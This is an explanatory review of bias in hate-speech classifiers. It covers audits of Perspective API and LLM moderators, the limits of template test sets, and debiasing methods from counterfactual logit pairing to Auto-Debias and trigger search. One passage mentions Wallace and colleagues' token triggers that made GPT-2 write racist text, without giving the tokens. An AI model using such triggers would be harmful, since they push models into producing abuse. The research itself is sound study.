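Perspective is one of the services that gave higher scores to LGBTQ terms, although HateCheck had found almost no difference in Perspective's accuracy between groups. The two results are compatible because Röttger and colleagues counted labels at a threshold of 0.5, and a score can rise considerably without crossing it. The service may also have changed between 2020 and 2024.

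When the auditors examined a sample of false alarms by hand, counter-speech made up 6% to 9% of them, depending on the service, reclaimed slurs up to 10%, and texts in dialect 1% to 7%. These are shares of the false alarms, not error rates, so a low figure may only mean that the datasets contained few such texts.

Perspective API is still running in early December 2026 but will close at the end of the month, and according to its notice, users will get no direct help moving to another service. Earlier results were already hard to repeat because Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every change, according to Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) in *Bye Bye Perspective API*. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 moved the other way. The 2026 paper comes with saved scores for 5.9 million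 texts, so researchers can still study the old results, but they will not be able to test new phrases on Perspective after it closes. Results from OpenAI's free moderation service can also be hard to repeat, because its model can change while its name stays the same.

Language models are taking over hate speech detection, and they do much better on HateCheck than earlier classifiers. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested four, and each had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on hateful and on harmless texts) above 0.95. But two of them missed hate against women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. One model had a similar problem with immigrants. The 8.3-point gap is large, because a model with a balanced accuracy above 0.95 misses fewer than 10% of hateful texts overall. It also resembles the 2020 result for women,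 even though the newer models are much better.

Reclaimed slurs are harder to classify. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) used 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs targeting black people, gay people or women. At least five members of the targeted community had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. The study compared these judgements with those of four general language models, four systems built for moderation, and Perspective.

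Agreement, measured with Cohen's kappa (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance), ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 and was almost always negative for the slur against black people. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a system that always answered "reclaimed" would be right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system beat that figure, and only when the prompt explained reclaimed usage.

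Among the other systems, explanations improved Google's Gemma 2 but made Llama 3 worse. ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, applies a written policy, and the researchers added a sentence allowing reclaimed language. Its F1 score on reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang conclude that the model became more lenient without getting better at telling the two apart. However, the larger fall for reclaimed uses suggests that it may have become slightly better at distinguishing them.

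These results do not settle how well current models perform. The annotators judged each post assuming its author belonged to the group, which a moderation system usually cannot know. The models are also old or small by late 2026 standards. WildGuard, which flagged every reclaimed use, is a filter for requests to chatbots, so social media posts are a poor test of it.

### Where phrase sets mislead

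People rarely write template sentences like "I am a [group] person, ask me anything", so error rates on templates do not predict how often a classifier errs in practice. Röttger and colleagues' annotators found few of the HateCheck texts unrealistic, but the texts average only nine words and lack the surrounding conversation. Borkan and colleagues' comparison suggests that templates understate bias but still identify many of the groups that suffer from it.

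Some weaknesses do carry over to real posts. Both BERT classifiers tested in HateCheck often mistook abuse of individuals, such as "You make me sick", for hate speech. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found similar confusion on real tweets, where 38% of those with the highest hate scores were offensive but attacked no protected group. Fully automated moderation would have removed much harmless content or left much hate speech online.

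A classifier that flags a harmless template sentence such as "I am a gay man" has made an error, even if people rarely write that sentence, and the short text makes the cause easy to find. Passing a template test is much weaker evidence than failing one. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result shows only the absence of one particular weakness, and they recommend using HateCheck alongside real posts, not in place of them.

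A fixed list also cannot reveal unequal treatment of groups it omits. HateCheck does not cover Jewish people, so it could not have revealed that Google's service flagged almost every sentence about them in the 2024 audit. It also does not cover people who belong to two groups at once, although one interviewee described receiving abuse both as a woman and as a black person. Groups on the list can also be lost when researchers combine resources. The 2024 auditors report that they got no sentences about disability from Dixon and colleagues' templates, although the original list includes "blind", "deaf" and "paralyzed". Apparently none of these matched the auditors' own terms.

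Translation creates further gaps. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten more languages but drops reclaimed slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalents.

One remedy is to have people mark the groups in real comments, as Borkan and colleagues did, although their crowd workers also chose from a fixed set of identities. Another is to have a language model find the terms. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) prompts a model to identify any social group in a Dutch sentence, including groups defined by class, age or profession, and to rewrite the sentence to be about other groups. One prompt also lets the model change other words so that the new sentence makes sense. This avoids some awkward templates, but people still need to check that the new sentence is as toxic as the old one.

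That check matters because swapping the group named in a sentence can change what the sentence means. "[Group] belong in a zoo" insults any group, but when applied to black people it also repeats an old racist comparison, so a higher score may be justified. "Black" and "white" are also colours, so they appear in many sentences that have nothing to do with people. Training a classifier to give both sentences in every counterfactual pair the same score would remove any justified differences along with the unfair ones.

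Comparing error rates requires weaker assumptions than comparing scores. If annotators agree that a sentence is hateful about both groups, a classifier should flag both versions, even if one is worse and deserves a higher score. HateCheck meets this condition because people checked its labels. But Hartmann and colleagues point out in their audit that error rates on real comments can be misleading. If the comments about one group include more borderline cases, a classifier will make more mistakes on them even if it treats the group's name no differently. Swapping names avoids this problem, so the two methods work best together.

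None of these sets shows how a classifier treats the people who write the texts. Dixon and colleagues studied comments about groups because they had no information about who wrote them. A classifier can give every group name the same score and still flag African-American English more often than other varieties. Hartmann and colleagues' 2026 review of research on Perspective cites evidence that Perspective and some academic classifiers flagged this dialect more often. Developers used Perspective to filter the training data of language models, and such filtering removes text in this dialect more often than other text.

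To measure bias against a dialect, researchers can compare error rates on real posts by people who speak it and people who don't. They can also rewrite a sentence in another dialect, but this changes many words at once and may alter the tone. Either way, the labels need to come from people who know the dialect. If the original raters mistook ordinary expressions for abuse, a classifier that repeats their mistakes will look accurate.

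## Retraining classifiers so that group names stop changing the answer

When a set of test phrases shows that a classifier treats groups unequally, developers can retrain it. Dixon and colleagues added harmless texts about the affected groups to the training data, but most of the variation between groups remained. Later methods swap the group names in the training texts, delete them, or penalise the classifier for relying on them. Most of these methods need a list of names, and they work much better for names on the list than for others.

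### Exchanging terms and pairing the scores

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, began with a toxicity classifier that gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02. They measure such differences with the counterfactual token fairness gap. Let f(x) be the score of a text x, and let x′ be a copy of the text with one identity term exchanged for another. The gap is the average difference over all such copies:

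gap(x) = mean of |f(x) − f(x′)|.

The gap for a dataset is the average over all texts that contain an identity term. Garg and colleagues tried to reduce it in three ways:

- Blinding replaces every listed identity term with the same placeholder.
- Augmentation adds copies of the training comments with the terms exchanged, and gives each copy the label of the original.
- Logit pairing adds a penalty to the training loss whenever a comment and its copy have different logits.

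With logit pairing, the loss is

Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ |g(x) − g(x′)|,

where J is the ordinary classification loss for the correct label y, g is the logit, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. To save computing time, training uses one randomly chosen copy of each comment.

The scores of 0.98 and 0.02 correspond to logits of 3.89 and −3.89, which differ by 7.78. Both sentences are harmless, so the classification loss for "Some people are straight" is only −ln 0.98 = 0.02. But with λ = 5, the penalty adds 5 × 7.78 = 38.9. After training with this λ, both sentences score 0.14. The classification loss for "Some people are straight" rises slightly to −ln 0.86 = 0.15, but the penalty is now zero.

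The table gives the scores of "Some people are gay" and of four versions that replace "gay" with another term. "Christian" was not on the list used in training. The last column is the gap for the original sentence, calculated from these four substitutions.

| Method | "gay" | "straight" | "Jewish" | "Muslim" | "Christian" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
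| Blinding | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Augmentation | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

Blinding makes the classifier treat the listed terms equally, but at a threshold of 0.5 it now flags four harmless sentences instead of one. The placeholder stands for every listed term, including those that occur mostly in abuse, and it scores 0.54 even by itself. Like Dixon and colleagues' sum of distances, the gap can be zero even for a poor classifier, so it makes sense to check error rates as well.

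For the full experiment, Garg and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on 160,000 Wikipedia comments. They used 35 identity terms in training and held out 12 others to test whether the benefits would extend to new terms. The table shows the average gaps on short comments from another internet forum.

| Method | Listed terms, harmless comments | Unlisted terms, harmless comments | Listed terms, toxic comments |
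|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.241 |
| Blinding | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.000 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.155 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.165 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.010 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.004 |

On harmless comments, logit pairing with λ = 5 reduced the gap by 99% for listed terms but by only 16% for unlisted ones. The equal score for "Christian" in the previous table is not typical of unlisted terms. Augmentation barely reduced the gap even for listed terms, and on harmless template sentences it raised the gap from 0.180 to 0.226.

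All of these methods exchange or replace single words, so they cannot turn "Christians go to church" into "Jews go to temple", which requires two changes. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) extends augmentation to texts with several identity-related words by changing them together.

### When the score should change

An identity term is sometimes the reason a comment is toxic. Garg and colleagues give the example of "That's so gay", which people use as an insult, and "That's so straight", which they don't. A classifier that gives both the same score must either miss the insult or flag the harmless sentence.

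The researchers expected fewer such cases among harmless comments, so they tried applying the penalty only to those. With λ = 1, this still reduced the gap on toxic comments from 0.241 to 0.029. The penalty had changed the embeddings of the identity terms, and the classifier uses the same embeddings for toxic and harmless comments. With λ = 5, the average cosine similarity between these embeddings (1 when they point in the same direction) was 0.81, compared with 0.25 after ordinary training. The classifier could barely distinguish the terms, so it treated them almost alike in insults too.

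Overall AUC hardly changed, staying between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method. But among comments with identity terms, the methods that reduced the gap most also missed more toxic ones. With λ = 5, logit pairing missed 83 toxic comments that the original classifier had caught, and caught only 20 that the original had missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 depended on which group was named, so the exchange problem explains only about a third of the new misses.

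A small penalty may be the better compromise. With λ = 0.05, the gap on harmless comments halved, and the terms' error rates also differed less, both for harmless comments flagged and for toxic comments missed. With λ = 5, the average difference in the share of toxic comments caught rose from 0.082 to 0.112.

### Penalising the weight of a group's name

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, used a penalty that needs no exchanged copies. It depends on how much an identity term contributes to the score of the text it appears in. For a word w in a text x, the importance is

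φ(w) = mean of [s(x) − s(x without w)],

where s is the logit for "hateful" minus the logit for "harmless". To calculate the mean, a language model repeatedly replaces the words near w, so φ(w) measures what the term adds whatever its neighbours are. The training loss is then

classification loss + α Σ φ(w)²,

with the sum taken over the listed terms in the text. If "Muslim" raises s by 1.2 on average, it adds 1.44α to the loss. The classifier can still respond to the word in a hateful combination, as long as the average effect stays small. Deleting the word would remove that possibility.

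The researchers trained BERT on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech. They penalised the model for relying on 25 words that a linear classifier had weighted heavily, such as "muslim" and "black". To measure false alarms, they used 12,500 New York Times articles containing these words and assumed all were harmless. The table shows percentages averaged over ten training runs.

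| Method | F1 score on hateful Gab posts | Hateful Gab posts caught | News articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 67.9 | 66.8 | 22.2 |
| Listed words deleted | 63.4 | 60.1 | 10.2 |
| Penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 69.0 | 16.8 |
| Penalty, α = 1 | 66.7 | 69.4 | 9.9 |

The stronger penalty cut false alarms by more than half without making the classifier miss more hate. Deleting the words cut false alarms by a similar amount, but the classifier missed more hate. F1 scores for ordinary BERT and the penalised versions differ little compared with the variation between runs, but the fall in false alarms is clear. When the training posts came from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, the stronger penalty reduced false alarms from 7.7% to 4.6%.

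Other words became more important after the penalty. Some, such as "poisoned" and "infection", make sense as signs of hate, but "stayed" rose the most among the new top 20, climbing more than 5,600 places. This suggests that the classifier may have come to rely less on group names but more on other irrelevant words. The news articles would not show that clearly, because Kennedy and colleagues selected them using the same 25 words that they had penalised.

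### Spreading attention without a list

Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, tested what happens when an important term is missing from the list. They trained a classifier with Kennedy and colleagues' method on English tweets labelled for misogyny, first using the full list and then leaving out "woman" and "women". They also tested their own method, which uses no list. The AUC in the table is Borkan and colleagues' measure, calculated for each term on harmless template sentences that contain it and hateful ones that don't, then averaged over the terms.

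| Method | AUC on template sentences | F1 score on misogynous tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 0.666 | 0.702 |
| Penalty on listed terms | 0.766 | 0.605 |
| Penalty without "woman" and "women" | 0.674 | 0.437 |
| Attention method, no list | 0.752 | 0.708 |

Removing the two words eliminated almost all of the penalty's benefit. This is a severe test, because every identity term in these template sentences is a synonym for "woman", but a developer who copies a list from another project could realistically make the same mistake. Even with the full list, the penalty lowered the F1 score on real tweets by about 0.10, which had not happened on Gab.

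The list-free method changes how BERT uses context. In each of its layers, BERT builds a new representation of every token from all the tokens in the text, using attention weights that add up to 1. The researchers noticed that words with strongly skewed labels tended to draw on little context. They measure this with entropy:

H = −Σ aⱼ ln aⱼ,

where aⱼ is the weight given to token j. If a token in a four-token text gives each token a weight of 0.25, H is ln 4, or 1.39, the highest possible value. If it gives itself 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, H is 0.17. Before calculating H, the method puts the weights through a function that makes them more even, which raises the second value to 1.28. The loss is then

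classification loss − α Σ H̄,

where H̄ is the average entropy of all tokens in a layer and the sum covers the layers. Higher entropy lowers the loss, so training favours tokens that draw on more of the text. Identity terms get no special treatment.

The researchers also report a 15% average decrease in what they call false negatives, but these errors are probably false positives, meaning harmless tweets wrongly flagged. The paper reverses the definitions of the two terms, and about 95% of the improvement came from harmless tweets.

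Results on two other datasets were weaker. On Italian tweets, the AUC rose from 0.475 to 0.487, still below the 0.5 expected from random ranking. On English tweets about many groups, it rose from 0.671 to 0.713. The F1 score on hateful tweets in the English dataset was 0.92, but 88% of its tweets are hateful, so a classifier that labeled every tweet hateful would score about 0.94.

### Finding the words automatically

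Another option is to let a program make the list. Greco, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *NLPGuard*, describe a system that does this in three steps:

1. Run the classifier on a collection of texts and use its gradients to estimate how much each word contributes to the predictions. Rank the words by their average contribution.
2. Ask a language model, here GPT-3.5 Turbo, which of the top words refer to characteristics that British equality law protects, such as race, religion or disability.
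3. Delete those words, or every sentence that contains them, from the training data and train a new classifier.

GPT-3.5 labeled as protected terms 93 of the 400 words that contributed most to toxic predictions in a BERT toxicity classifier trained on Wikipedia comments. Using a fixed list of 51 terms from earlier research, including Dixon and colleagues' work, would have identified only 9 of them. GPT-3.5 also identified indirect references like "headscarf". But two experts counted only 72 and 66 protected terms, so 93 is probably somewhat high.

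After retraining, Greco and colleagues ranked the words again. The table shows how many protected terms appeared among the top words, and how many of those terms were new. The ranking covers 400 words for toxicity and 200 for each kind of sentiment.

| Texts and prediction | Before | After deleting words | After deleting sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments, toxic | 93 | 40 (19 new) | 37 (21 new) |
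| Company reviews, toxic | 76 | 19 (8 new) | 16 (8 new) |
| Political posts, negative | 16 | 16 (14 new) | 8 (6 new) |
| Political posts, positive | 11 | 11 (9 new) | 5 (4 new) |

Deleting the words from the sentiment data removed nearly all of the original terms from the ranking, but because the ranking has a fixed length, an equal number of other words replaced them. Some of these may have been just below the cut-off before, while others may have gained weight because they were still linked to the same labels. Greco and colleagues' system could find the new terms in a second round, but the published results stop after one.

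Accuracy did not fall. For the Wikipedia classifier, the F1 score averaged over toxic and harmless comments rose from 0.815 to 0.828 after word deletion, and false alarms fell. The main weakness is the fairness measure, which counts protected terms near the top of a ranking. A classifier might have fewer such terms there and still score "gay" much higher than "straight". BERT also retains information about the deleted words from pretraining, and they will appear in new texts, but it has not learned from the training data when they are harmless. Measuring the counterfactual gap before and after deletion would show whether this matters.

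Greco and colleagues also compared their system with the attention method on the task of predicting people's occupations from online biographies. Word deletion left fewer protected terms among the top 400 for three of four occupations and the same number for the fourth. For physicians, the attention method increased the number of protected terms from 24 to 28, so spreading attention over more words does not always move a classifier away from protected terms.

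Language models can also write the copies in which group names are swapped. In *LLM-based Adversarial Dataset Augmentation for Automatic Media Bias Detection*, Wessel (2025) used GPT-3.5 to find words for gender, religion, politics and similar categories in news sentences and replace them with alternatives. Wessel then trained a RoBERTa-based classifier on the original sentences and 10,986 altered ones, which kept the labels of the originals.

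This worked well for political affiliation, where F1 scores for sentences about left-wing, right-wing and centrist politics rose from 0.91, 0.80 and 0.88 to 0.96, 0.91 and 0.96. For gender, the scores fell from 0.68 for male terms, 0.75 for female terms and 0.69 for non-binary terms to 0.54 for all three. The classifier now treated the terms equally but was little better than guessing, since half of the test sentences were biased. Some of the copied labels may have been wrong. Wessel points out that "She is caring and nurturing" fits a stereotype, while the same sentence about a man goes against one.

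### Swear words and dialect

Surface features other than group names can also mislead a toxicity classifier. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tested whether general methods for removing spurious correlations also work for swear words and African-American English. They used RoBERTa and 86,000 tweets, about 32,000 of them toxic.

One method trains two models together. A simple model receives only the frequency of certain listed words, or only the probability that a tweet is in a given dialect. The main model, RoBERTa, receives the whole tweet. Training combines their predictions, so RoBERTa gains little from learning what the simple model already predicts. Developers then discard the simple model. Another method keeps only the third of the training tweets for which a classifier had low confidence in the correct label. These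 tweets are less likely to contain an obvious word that reveals the label.

The table shows each classifier's F1 score on toxic tweets and the percentage of harmless tweets it flagged. Zhou and colleagues tested the relabelling method, shown in the last row, only for dialect.

| Training | F1 score | With minority identity terms | With swear words | In African-American English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
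| Ordinary | 92.3 | 10.2 | 64.7 | 16.8 |
| Alongside a listed-words model | 86.9 | 11.2 | 44.6 | not tested |
| Alongside a dialect model | 92.3 | not tested | not tested | 16.1 |
| Hardest third of tweets | 92.6 | 6.3 | 62.0 | 13.7 |
| Tweets relabelled | 91.6 | not tested | not tested | 12.7 |

Training alongside the listed-words model reduced false alarms for swear words by 20 percentage points, but the classifier still flagged nearly half of the harmless tweets that contained them. Its F1 score fell by more than 5 points, and false alarms for identity terms did not fall. Training on only the hardest tweets reduced false alarms for identity terms but barely changed them for swear words.

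Zhou and colleagues also tested the classifiers on 3,000 sentences written by hand to reverse the usual link between swearing and toxicity. Only 300 are toxic, and almost none of those contain a swear word. One is "Cheese is made by french people who smell". The classifiers trained alongside a simpler model did better than the ordinary one, but those trained on filtered tweets did not. All of them, including those that raised fewer false alarms for swearing, were poor at finding toxicity without obvious words.

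The results for dialect were worse. Among tweets by people who had stated their race, the ordinary classifier flagged 12.6% of those by African American authors and 7.2% of those by white authors, a ratio of 1.74. The classifier trained on the hardest third flagged 11.7% and 6.4% respectively, so the ratio rose to 1.84, even though false alarms on African American English had fallen in the other test. Nobody had labelled these tweets for toxicity, so treating the whole difference as bias assumes that both groups write toxic tweets equally often.

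Correcting labels worked better. The researchers had GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, rewrite tweets from African-American English into the English more typical of white Americans. If a classifier classified the rewritten version of a "toxic" tweet as harmless, they changed the original tweet's label. They changed the labels of 954 of the 8,260 toxic tweets in the dialect. After retraining, the classifier flagged 10.6% of tweets by African American authors and 6.9% of those by white authors, a ratio of 1.53.

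The researchers agreed with 84% of the changes in a sample of 50, but they warn against using the procedure in real systems. The procedure also doesn't separate dialect from swearing. In one example, GPT-3 replaced a swear word with "like", so the classifier may have accepted the new version because the swear word was gone. Still, the result supports the view that some of the bias came from the original labels. The slightly lower F1 score is weak evidence of harm, because the test tweets contain the same kind of labelling mistakes.

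### Training without group labels

A dialect differs from other varieties in too many ways for a list of words to cover it, and developers rarely know which authors use it. Yin, Wang and Ling (2025), in *MABR*, describe a method that needs neither a list nor information about authors. It looks for texts on which the classifier seems to be taking shortcuts:

1. At each layer, a small detector learns to predict from the text's representation whether the main classifier will get the text right. The detector does not see the correct label.
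2. If a detector confidently predicts success, the method marks the text as suspicious, on the theory that an obvious feature gives away the answer. It also marks texts that the classifier gets wrong.
3. Another small model learns to tell marked texts from unmarked ones. The main classifier's training reverses this model's gradient, which pushes its representations towards ones in which the two kinds of text look alike.

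Yin and colleagues tested the method on classifying the sentiment of tweets in African-American and mainstream American English, and on predicting occupations from biographies of men and women. For each label, they compared how often the classifier identified it correctly in each group. If it recognised 80% of female nurses and 60% of male nurses, the gap for "nurse" would be 0.20. They then squared the gaps for all labels, averaged the squares and took the square root.

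For sentiment, this measure fell from 0.243 to 0.137 with BERT, while accuracy fell only from 77.1% to 76.6%. R-LACE, which uses group labels to remove information about the group from the classifier's representations, reduced the gap almost as much, to 0.140, but its accuracy was 73.9%. For occupations, the new method reduced the gap from 0.135 to 0.101 and lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, while R-LACE reduced the gap only to 0.133.

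These results are good for a method that doesn't use group labels, but the reason it works is less clear. For BERT on the sentiment task, the detectors were right at least 79% of the time. The classifier itself was right about 77% of the time, so a detector that always predicted success would have done nearly as well. A confident prediction may also mean only that a text is easy, such as a tweet that plainly expresses delight. Yin and colleagues did show that the detectors contribute something, since the occupation gap rose from 0.101 to 0.128 with detection at only one layer.

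These researchers retrained only small convolutional networks and BERT-type models, so the results may not carry over to the much larger language models of 2026. Penalties and reversed gradients also require control over a model's training. A customer who can only send texts to a commercial service could replace group names with a placeholder before sending them, but would need a list of the names, and the service's model would not have been trained with the placeholder.

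## Searching for phrases that draw out bias, and using them to reduce it

Retraining usually starts from a list of group names. Some researchers instead search for phrases that make a model treat groups as differently as possible, or that make it write favorably about every group, and use those phrases to reduce bias. Most of this work is on models that fill in missing words or write text. The work matters for classification because developers build classifiers on these models, and some experiments measured the effects on those classifiers.

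### Prompts that divide men and women

BERT and its relatives are masked language models, which are trained to predict blanked-out words. BERT completes "The man had a job as" with "manager", but with "receptionist" if the sentence is about a woman. *Auto-Debias* (Guo, Yang and Abbasi, 2022) describes a method that searches for prompts that produce such differences, then trains the model to make the same predictions for both groups.

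The search needs a measure of how far two sets of predictions differ, and Guo and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let p₁ to pₘ be the probabilities that the model gives to a list of stereotype words after each of m group words, and let M be their average. Then

JSD = (1/m) Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ M), where KL(p ‖ M) = Σᵥ p(v) ln [p(v) / M(v)]

and v runs over the stereotype words. Suppose the list contains only "manager" and "receptionist". A prompt gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 after "he", but 0.4 and 0.6 after "she", so the averages are 0.6 and 0.4. The calculation is

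- for "he": 0.8 ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4) = 0.092
- for "she": 0.4 ln(0.4/0.6) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.081

and the divergence is the mean of the two, 0.086. A prompt with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 after "he" and the reverse after "she" would score 0.368. The divergence is zero when the predictions are identical, and for two groups it cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.693.

The method has three steps:

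1. Put each of 5,000 common words between a group word and a blank, and measure the divergence for pairs such as "he" and "she". Keep the 100 words with the highest values.
2. Extend each of these with each of the 5,000 words and keep the best 100 of the 500,000 results. Repeat until the prompts are five words long, which gives 500 prompts in all.
3. Fine-tune the model on the 500 prompts to make the same divergence as small as possible.

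This is a beam search that needs no gradients. Some of the prompts it found for BERT are suggestive, such as "professional" and "political", while others are gibberish, such as "united former feature right and". Guo and colleagues compare the procedure to adversarial training but say that the prompts are not adversarial examples. A blank after "he professional" has no correct answer, so the model cannot get it wrong.

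The table shows the results for gender. SEAT tests whether a model's embeddings link men and women to different things, such as careers and family, and 0 means no difference. CrowS-Pairs measures how often the model gives the more stereotyped of two sentences a higher probability, and 50% is neutral. The last two columns give the scores of classifiers built on each model, one for sentiment and one for whether a sentence is grammatical.

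| Model | SEAT | CrowS-Pairs (%) | Sentiment | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.35 | 57.6 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| BERT after Auto-Debias | 0.14 | 54.9 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| ALBERT | 0.28 | 56.9 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| ALBERT after Auto-Debias | 0.18 | 47.9 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| RoBERTa | 0.67 | 55.0 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| RoBERTa after Auto-Debias | 0.20 | 49.8 | 0.94 | 0.46 |

Bias fell on both tests for all three models. The correction slightly overshot in ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, which now preferred the stereotyped version in only 43.6% of the sentence pairs that express a stereotype, where an unbiased model would score 50%. Racial bias was harder to reduce in BERT. Its average SEAT score fell only from 0.23 to 0.18, and bias grew on one of the five racial tests.

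The classifiers kept nearly all their accuracy, except RoBERTa on the grammar task. These scores measure only accuracy, so they don't show whether a sentiment classifier built on the corrected BERT treats texts about men and women more equally.

A later test found much greater damage to the model's language ability. *Robust Debias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) compared Auto-Debias with its own method on StereoSet, where a model chooses among a stereotyped completion, one that contradicts the stereotype, and a nonsensical one. After Auto-Debias, BERT chose the stereotype over its opposite 53.2% of the time, which is close to neutral. However, it chose a meaningful completion over nonsense only 63.7% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The other four methods in the comparison scored between 75% and 85% on this measure.

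Gandhi and colleagues had a rival method to promote and may not have tuned Auto-Debias carefully. But Guo and colleagues themselves warn that training for longer can bring the SEAT score very close to zero while damaging the model's language ability. This can happen because the loss function rewards equal predictions whether or not they are sensible, so a model that filled every blank at random would satisfy it perfectly.

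### Stereotypes of more than one word

Auto-Debias handles only stereotypes that fit into a single blank, such as "receptionist". In *General Phrase Debiaser*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2023) extended it to phrases such as "mathematical theory" and "dance art". To avoid listing phrases by hand, they chose a few seed words for mathematics, art and science, then collected linked Wikipedia phrases with embeddings close to those of the seeds. They took the career phrases from earlier work.

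To score a two-token phrase, the method puts two blanks after the prompt and adds the first token's logit at the first blank to the second token's logit at the second. It then turns the totals for all phrases of the same length into probabilities. If "mathematical theory" has a total of 5.0 after "he" and "dance art" has 4.0, their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. If the totals are swapped after "she", the divergence between the two distributions is about 0.11. The rest works like Auto-Debias, except that the fine-tuning adjusts only the predictions for the listed phrases, to limit the effect on unrelated words.

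The average SEAT score for gender fell from 0.35 to 0.12 for BERT, from 0.72 to 0.16 for ALBERT, and from 0.79 to 0.52 for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Classifiers built on the models performed almost as well as before. BERT's score on grammar fell from 0.59 to 0.56, and its scores on sentiment and inference did not change.

The gain over Auto-Debias is uncertain. Shi and colleagues give Auto-Debias a score of 0.20 on BERT, but the original paper reports 0.14, which is hardly different from 0.12. SEAT also favors this method, because its gender tests cover the same four topics the researchers chose for training (careers, mathematics, art and science), and they used SEAT's own sentence templates to select the phrases. Stereotypes outside those topics, such as ones about nursing or leadership, would better test whether the model had become less biased in general.

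### Triggers that change how a model writes about people

Unlike fine-tuning, adding a phrase to the start of the input doesn't require control of the model's weights, although finding an effective phrase may. Wallace and colleagues had used their trigger search to find six tokens that made GPT-2 write racist text regardless of the rest of the input. Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2020) used the same search for new goals in *Towards Controllable Biases in Language Generation*.

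They measure bias by regard, which is how a text affects the way people see the person it describes. Regard differs from sentiment. A sentence about a man known for his kindness who died alone is sad, but it shows positive regard for him. The researchers took 302 sample phrases with negative, neutral or positive regard, such as "a thief" and "an inspiration for her students". Let F(r, d) be the total log probability that GPT-2 gives to the samples with regard r when they follow the trigger and a prompt about group d, such as "The woman was described as". To make the model write badly of men and well of women, the search maximises

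F(negative, man) + F(positive, woman) − F(positive, man) − F(negative, woman).

To reduce bias, it maximises

F(neutral, man) + F(positive, man) + F(neutral, woman) + F(positive, woman) − F(negative, man) − F(negative, woman).

The second formula selects only for kinder text about both men and women, with no term for the difference between them. The researchers expected the difference to shrink as a result, and it did for all three pairs tested: men and women, black and white people, and gay and straight people. The first kind of trigger could reverse the model's existing bias as well as increase it. Readers' ratings of a sample of the texts broadly agreed with the automatic scores (correlation 0.69).

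The triggers did not harm the grammar. In the tests on race, texts written with triggers scored 4.8 to 5.0 out of 5, compared with 4.9 without them. But the triggers changed what the texts were about. One trigger that reduced racial bias contained "Leica" and "natureconservancy", and GPT-2 began describing people in terms of photography and nature. A trigger containing "Ministers" and "UNESCO" produced text about international relations that often used "terrorist" and "criminal" for black people and "diplomat" for white people.

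The researchers also tested DialoGPT, a chatbot based on GPT-2, by asking questions about people with names common among black or white Americans. The average regard of its answers was 0.30 for black names and 0.37 for white names. Putting a trigger in front of the question raised the averages to 0.53 and 0.52. The gap also narrowed for names that the search had not used, from 0.08 to 0.02.

The original gap of 0.07 is less certain than the published p-value of about 10⁻¹¹⁴ suggests. When Sheng and colleagues split the names at random, the gaps between the two halves had a standard deviation of 0.03. The original gap is about 2.3 times that, which would occur by chance roughly 2% of the time. The published p-value seems to come from dividing the gap by the standard error of the 100 random splits, which is a tenth of the standard deviation.

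### Removing the bias or covering it

When DialoGPT was asked what Shanice was known for, it answered "Fighting people?" With the trigger "MITkjRole Advent agile pace" in front of the question, it replied that she was a professor at MIT. The second answer is kinder, but the trigger contained the university's name, so it may have only changed the topic without changing the model's associations with the name Shanice.

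A trigger doesn't change the model's weights, so the bias returns when the phrase is removed. Even while present, the phrase can shrink the gap in probabilities between groups without changing how the model distinguishes them. Suppose the logit for negative text is −1.0 for one group and −1.6 for another. The probabilities are 0.27 and 0.17, a gap of 0.10. If a trigger lowers both logits by 2, the probabilities fall to 0.05 and 0.03, a gap of 0.02, but the logits still differ by 0.6. Readers do see less negative text about either group, but a prompt that invites criticism could raise both logits and bring back the gap.

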